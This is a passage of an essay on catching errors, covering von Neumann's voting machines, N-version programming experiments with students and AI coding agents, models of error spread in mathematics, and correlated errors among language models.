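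The part that counts the votes can also fail. If it reverses the correct count with probability ε, and each of the three inputs is wrong with probability p, the error rate after a vote is ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³). When ε is below one sixth, repeated voting can hold the error rate steady at slightly above ε. For example, parts that fail 8% of the time give a final error rate of about 10%. When ε is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts towards 50% however often the machine votes. A fallible checker can therefore keep errors under control if it is reliable enough, which is a practical answer to the endless series of doubts about whether each checker needs its own check.

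A complete machine needs more reliable parts, because some parts must combine different signals, and then errors add up instead of being outvoted. For his full construction, von Neumann needed parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. Each extra step in the longest chain also roughly tripled the number of parts, so a chain of 20 steps would need about 3.5 billion parts, which he called impractical.

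In his second design, a bundle of many lines carried each signal, and the machine repeatedly took votes among groups of three lines. If 21% of the lines in a bundle are wrong, one round of voting reduces that to about 12%. The machine had to shuffle the lines between rounds, because lines from the same vote would all be right or wrong together. With enough lines, the final error rate could be arbitrarily small. Gács (1986) similarly concluded that reliable computing with unreliable parts needs a great deal of parallel work and constant upkeep of stored information.

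According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required neurons more reliable than he could expect in a real brain. His machines corrected themselves without an outside check, but only because their copies failed independently. Independent failure is easier to arrange for electrical parts than for people or programs.

### Programs that failed together

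By the 1980s, some safety systems relied on separately written programs. Two such programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed. In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Once a student's program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million inputs, the same for every program, and compared its output with that of a carefully tested reference program.

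The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. Independent failures would have produced only about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, but more than one student handled only one of these cases. The specification did not cause these errors. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing may remove the random mistakes and leave the shared ones.

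Voting would still have helped. By the published counts, an average single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average group of three would have had a wrong majority on about 37, a reduction of about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the group's figure would have been about one, a reduction of at least 600-fold.

Supporters of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had been cautious in the original paper because the experiment used student programmers and one small problem, and they did not conclude that nobody should use the method.

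Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

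Many of these programs had used the wrong circle. The specification required them to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains the points. They instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 0.5), the smallest circle has a radius of 2, but the one through all three has a radius of 4.25.

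In this experiment, majority votes among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Most of the gain probably came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times and accounted for over half of all failures. Voting helped the agents' programs much less than it would have helped the students', although the two experiments used different inputs and reference programs.

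### Errors in a growing body of results

Mathematicians often check a result because they want to build on it. They seldom have three people prove the same theorem separately and then vote. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple model of how errors spread and disappear when people check the results they want to build on.

In the model, new results arrive one at a time. Each builds on one earlier result, and is more likely to build on one that many others already use. Each new result has a fixed chance of containing an error, and everything that depends on an error counts as false. A fixed share of authors check their new result and the chain behind it, up to a certain number of links back. If a check reaches an error or an already rejected result, everyone rejects the results on that path and stops building on them. Other branches that grew from the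 same error can keep growing until another check reaches them.

The simplest case starts with one error and adds no new ones:

| Share of authors who check | Links checked | What happens to the error's effects |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6/7 | At least 5 | They die out with certainty |
| At most 1/4 | Any number above 1 | They can survive forever |
| Any share below 1 | 2 | They can survive forever |

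Shallow checks fail because they expose an error only if the new result is close enough to the error itself or to something people have already rejected. Once a long line of results depends on the error, many of them are too far from either for a shallow check to expose the problem.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues count the surviving false branches and their endpoints to show that errors survive when few authors check. If a share c of authors check, this count rises on average by more than 1/2 − 2c with each new result, so it tends to grow when c is at most 1/4. They do not know what happens when c is between 1/4 and 6/7. Even at low checking rates, deep checks can limit the damage. If a quarter of authors look back 26 links, each false branch becomes a negligible share of the whole.

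Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues (2023), in *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes*, extended the model to results that depend on several earlier ones, and allowed a small share of deliberately chosen false results. They proved that errors still die out if enough authors check deeply enough, and that errors can survive whenever the share of authors who check is smaller than the share of new results with errors. Their proof that errors die out also covers checks that miss some errors. If every author checked but caught only 60% of errors, as in the spreadsheet experiments, the effect would be the same as perfect checks by 60% of authors. Nobody knows whether errors die out at that rate in the simplest model.

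The model is harsher than real mathematics because in it everything built on an error is false. In practice, later results often need only the theorem, which may be true even if its proof is wrong. The model is realistic in that results are checked only when someone uses them. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues benefited from such checks themselves, and they thank four readers for finding mistakes in earlier versions of their paper. One of the four, Anna Brandenberger, co-authored the follow-up.

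### Why theorems outlive faulty proofs

De Millo and colleagues argued that mathematicians' trust in theorems comes from a social process and owes little to checking every logical step. An author explains a proof to colleagues and rewrites it, and referees read it. If people find it interesting, they restate it, generalise it and connect it with other subjects. Gauss found at least six proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about remainders of square numbers, and mathematicians now know over fifty. The topologist William Thurston later argued, similarly, that mathematics is reliable mainly because mathematicians think carefully about ideas rather than because they check proofs formally.

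Understanding helps explain why a theorem can turn out to be true even though its proof was wrong. Mathematicians usually have reasons to believe a statement before they prove it, such as examples, analogies and useful consequences. Suppose 95% of the statements they try to prove are true, and they are equally likely to publish a faulty proof whether the statement is true or false. Then 95% of faulty proofs would have true conclusions, even though the proofs added no evidence. A person who knows why a proof works can also often save part of it, as Heawood did with Kempe's proof.

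Mathematicians discover many false theorems by using them, because the theorems eventually conflict with an example or another result. A false step in the proof of a true theorem causes no such conflict. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* also concludes that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than false claims, but its author admits the evidence is anecdotal. Selection bias probably exaggerates the difference, since people are more likely to remember a faulty proof of a famous true theorem than a false theorem that its author withdrew.

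A calculation has little of this protection. Nobody had any reason to expect a particular 600th digit of π before Shanks calculated it, so a mistake in his work would make the answer wrong too.

Shared beliefs can also be wrong. For some two thousand years, geometers from Ptolemy to Legendre published attractive proofs of Euclid's parallel postulate from his other assumptions, though no such proof is possible. De Millo and colleagues describe another case, in which American and Japanese topologists obtained contradictory results. Comparing the results revealed that at least one proof was wrong, but neither group could find a mistake by reading the other's proof carefully, though both had every reason to look for one. A third group then obtained the American result by a different proof, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

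These arguments still leave a need for outside checks, which colleagues, later users and people who find alternative proofs all provide. De Millo and colleagues disagreed with supporters of formal verification about which checks work. They predicted that formal verification of programs was bound to fail because nobody could read or discuss the results. Proof assistants have since checked proofs that nobody could referee completely, though the concern about readability still applies to the definitions.

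Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, discusses the more radical argument that, because people make mistakes in proofs, a proof may be no more reliable than a good test that falls short of proof. Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers, for instance, can make the chance of wrongly accepting a composite number as small as desired. It would be reasonable to trust that test more than a very long proof that nobody had checked.

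### Checking one's own work by a second method

A person can sometimes check their own work independently by using a different method. Ferguson tested his arctangents against a separate calculation, and the Gerbicz check lets a computer test its own squarings. Both count as outside checks because they use a different process, even though the same worker carries them out. Repeating the same steps is a much weaker check, as Baily found with the position of χ Cephei.

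Hume gave the example of merchants, who relied on the structure of their accounts as well as on the accountant's skill. He probably meant double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction as both a debit and a credit, so the two totals should match. The totals will differ by £9 if a clerk writes £45 instead of £54 on one side, but they will still match if the clerk makes the same mistake on both sides or forgets the transaction.

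A second method therefore works best for catching slips. It can miss a misunderstanding of the problem, like that of the students who forgot that each crew had two people, because the same misunderstanding can affect both methods.

A second proof usually confirms only the theorem. Gauss's later proofs of quadratic reciprocity, for example, could not show that every line of his first was right. Finding a second proof may also take years, so authors often test a claim on small cases instead. A few small cases can't prove a general claim, but they can quickly expose a false one. The agents, for instance, found a counterexample to a lemma in a group of only 120 elements.

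The author also has to take a failed test seriously, which Voevodsky and Kapranov did not do with the objection to their theorem. A person who wants a proof to be right can explain a disagreement away, which a program that compares two numbers does not do.

### What carries over to language models

Both people and language models make errors that cause further errors. *FoE* (2026) describes mistakes in a model's written reasoning as a family tree that grows when later steps reuse a wrong result. If each error causes an average of 0.5 further errors, one original mistake leads to two errors in total, counting itself. At an average of 0.9, the total is ten. Catching the first mistake early therefore prevents far more errors than catching one of the last, as it did for human computers adding columns of differences.

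Human fatigue has only a loose parallel in models, which do not get tired but can make more frequent errors as their own text and mistakes accumulate. Starting again with an empty context removes that influence at once, whereas a person who rests before rereading a proof cannot deliberately forget a mistaken assumption.

Repeating work is also far easier for a model than for a person. Delaunay could not reasonably have been expected to spend another twenty years recalculating the Moon's motion, but a model can repeat a step many times. With voting on each move, one model made more than a million moves without an error. Voting removes random slips very well, but it helps much less on a step that the model usually gets wrong. In that case, von Neumann's formula implies that more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

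Copies of the same model share the most blind spots, and using different models only partly solves the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that are particularly tempting. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and warns that it weakens one model's ability to check another.

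Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging three forecasts with errors of similar size reduces the expected squared error by only about 15% when the errors have a correlation of 0.77, compared with about 53% when the correlation is 0.2. The models in these three studies are no longer the latest, so the exact figures may have changed.

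Human readers also lose some of the clues they normally use to find errors when they check AI proofs. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Mohammed Abouzaid describes mistakes in these proofs that no person who understood the words would make, so skipping the routine steps, as referees often do, is riskier.

AI also changes the balance between producing results and checking them. Suppose people carefully check half of the new results in a field. If AI increases the output tenfold and the number of careful readers stays the same, the checked share falls to 5%. In the simplest version of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' model, a 5% share is well inside the range where the effects of an error can last forever. Proof assistants increase checking, but only of results that somebody has formalized. For those results,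 they correspond in the model to universal checking at unlimited depth.
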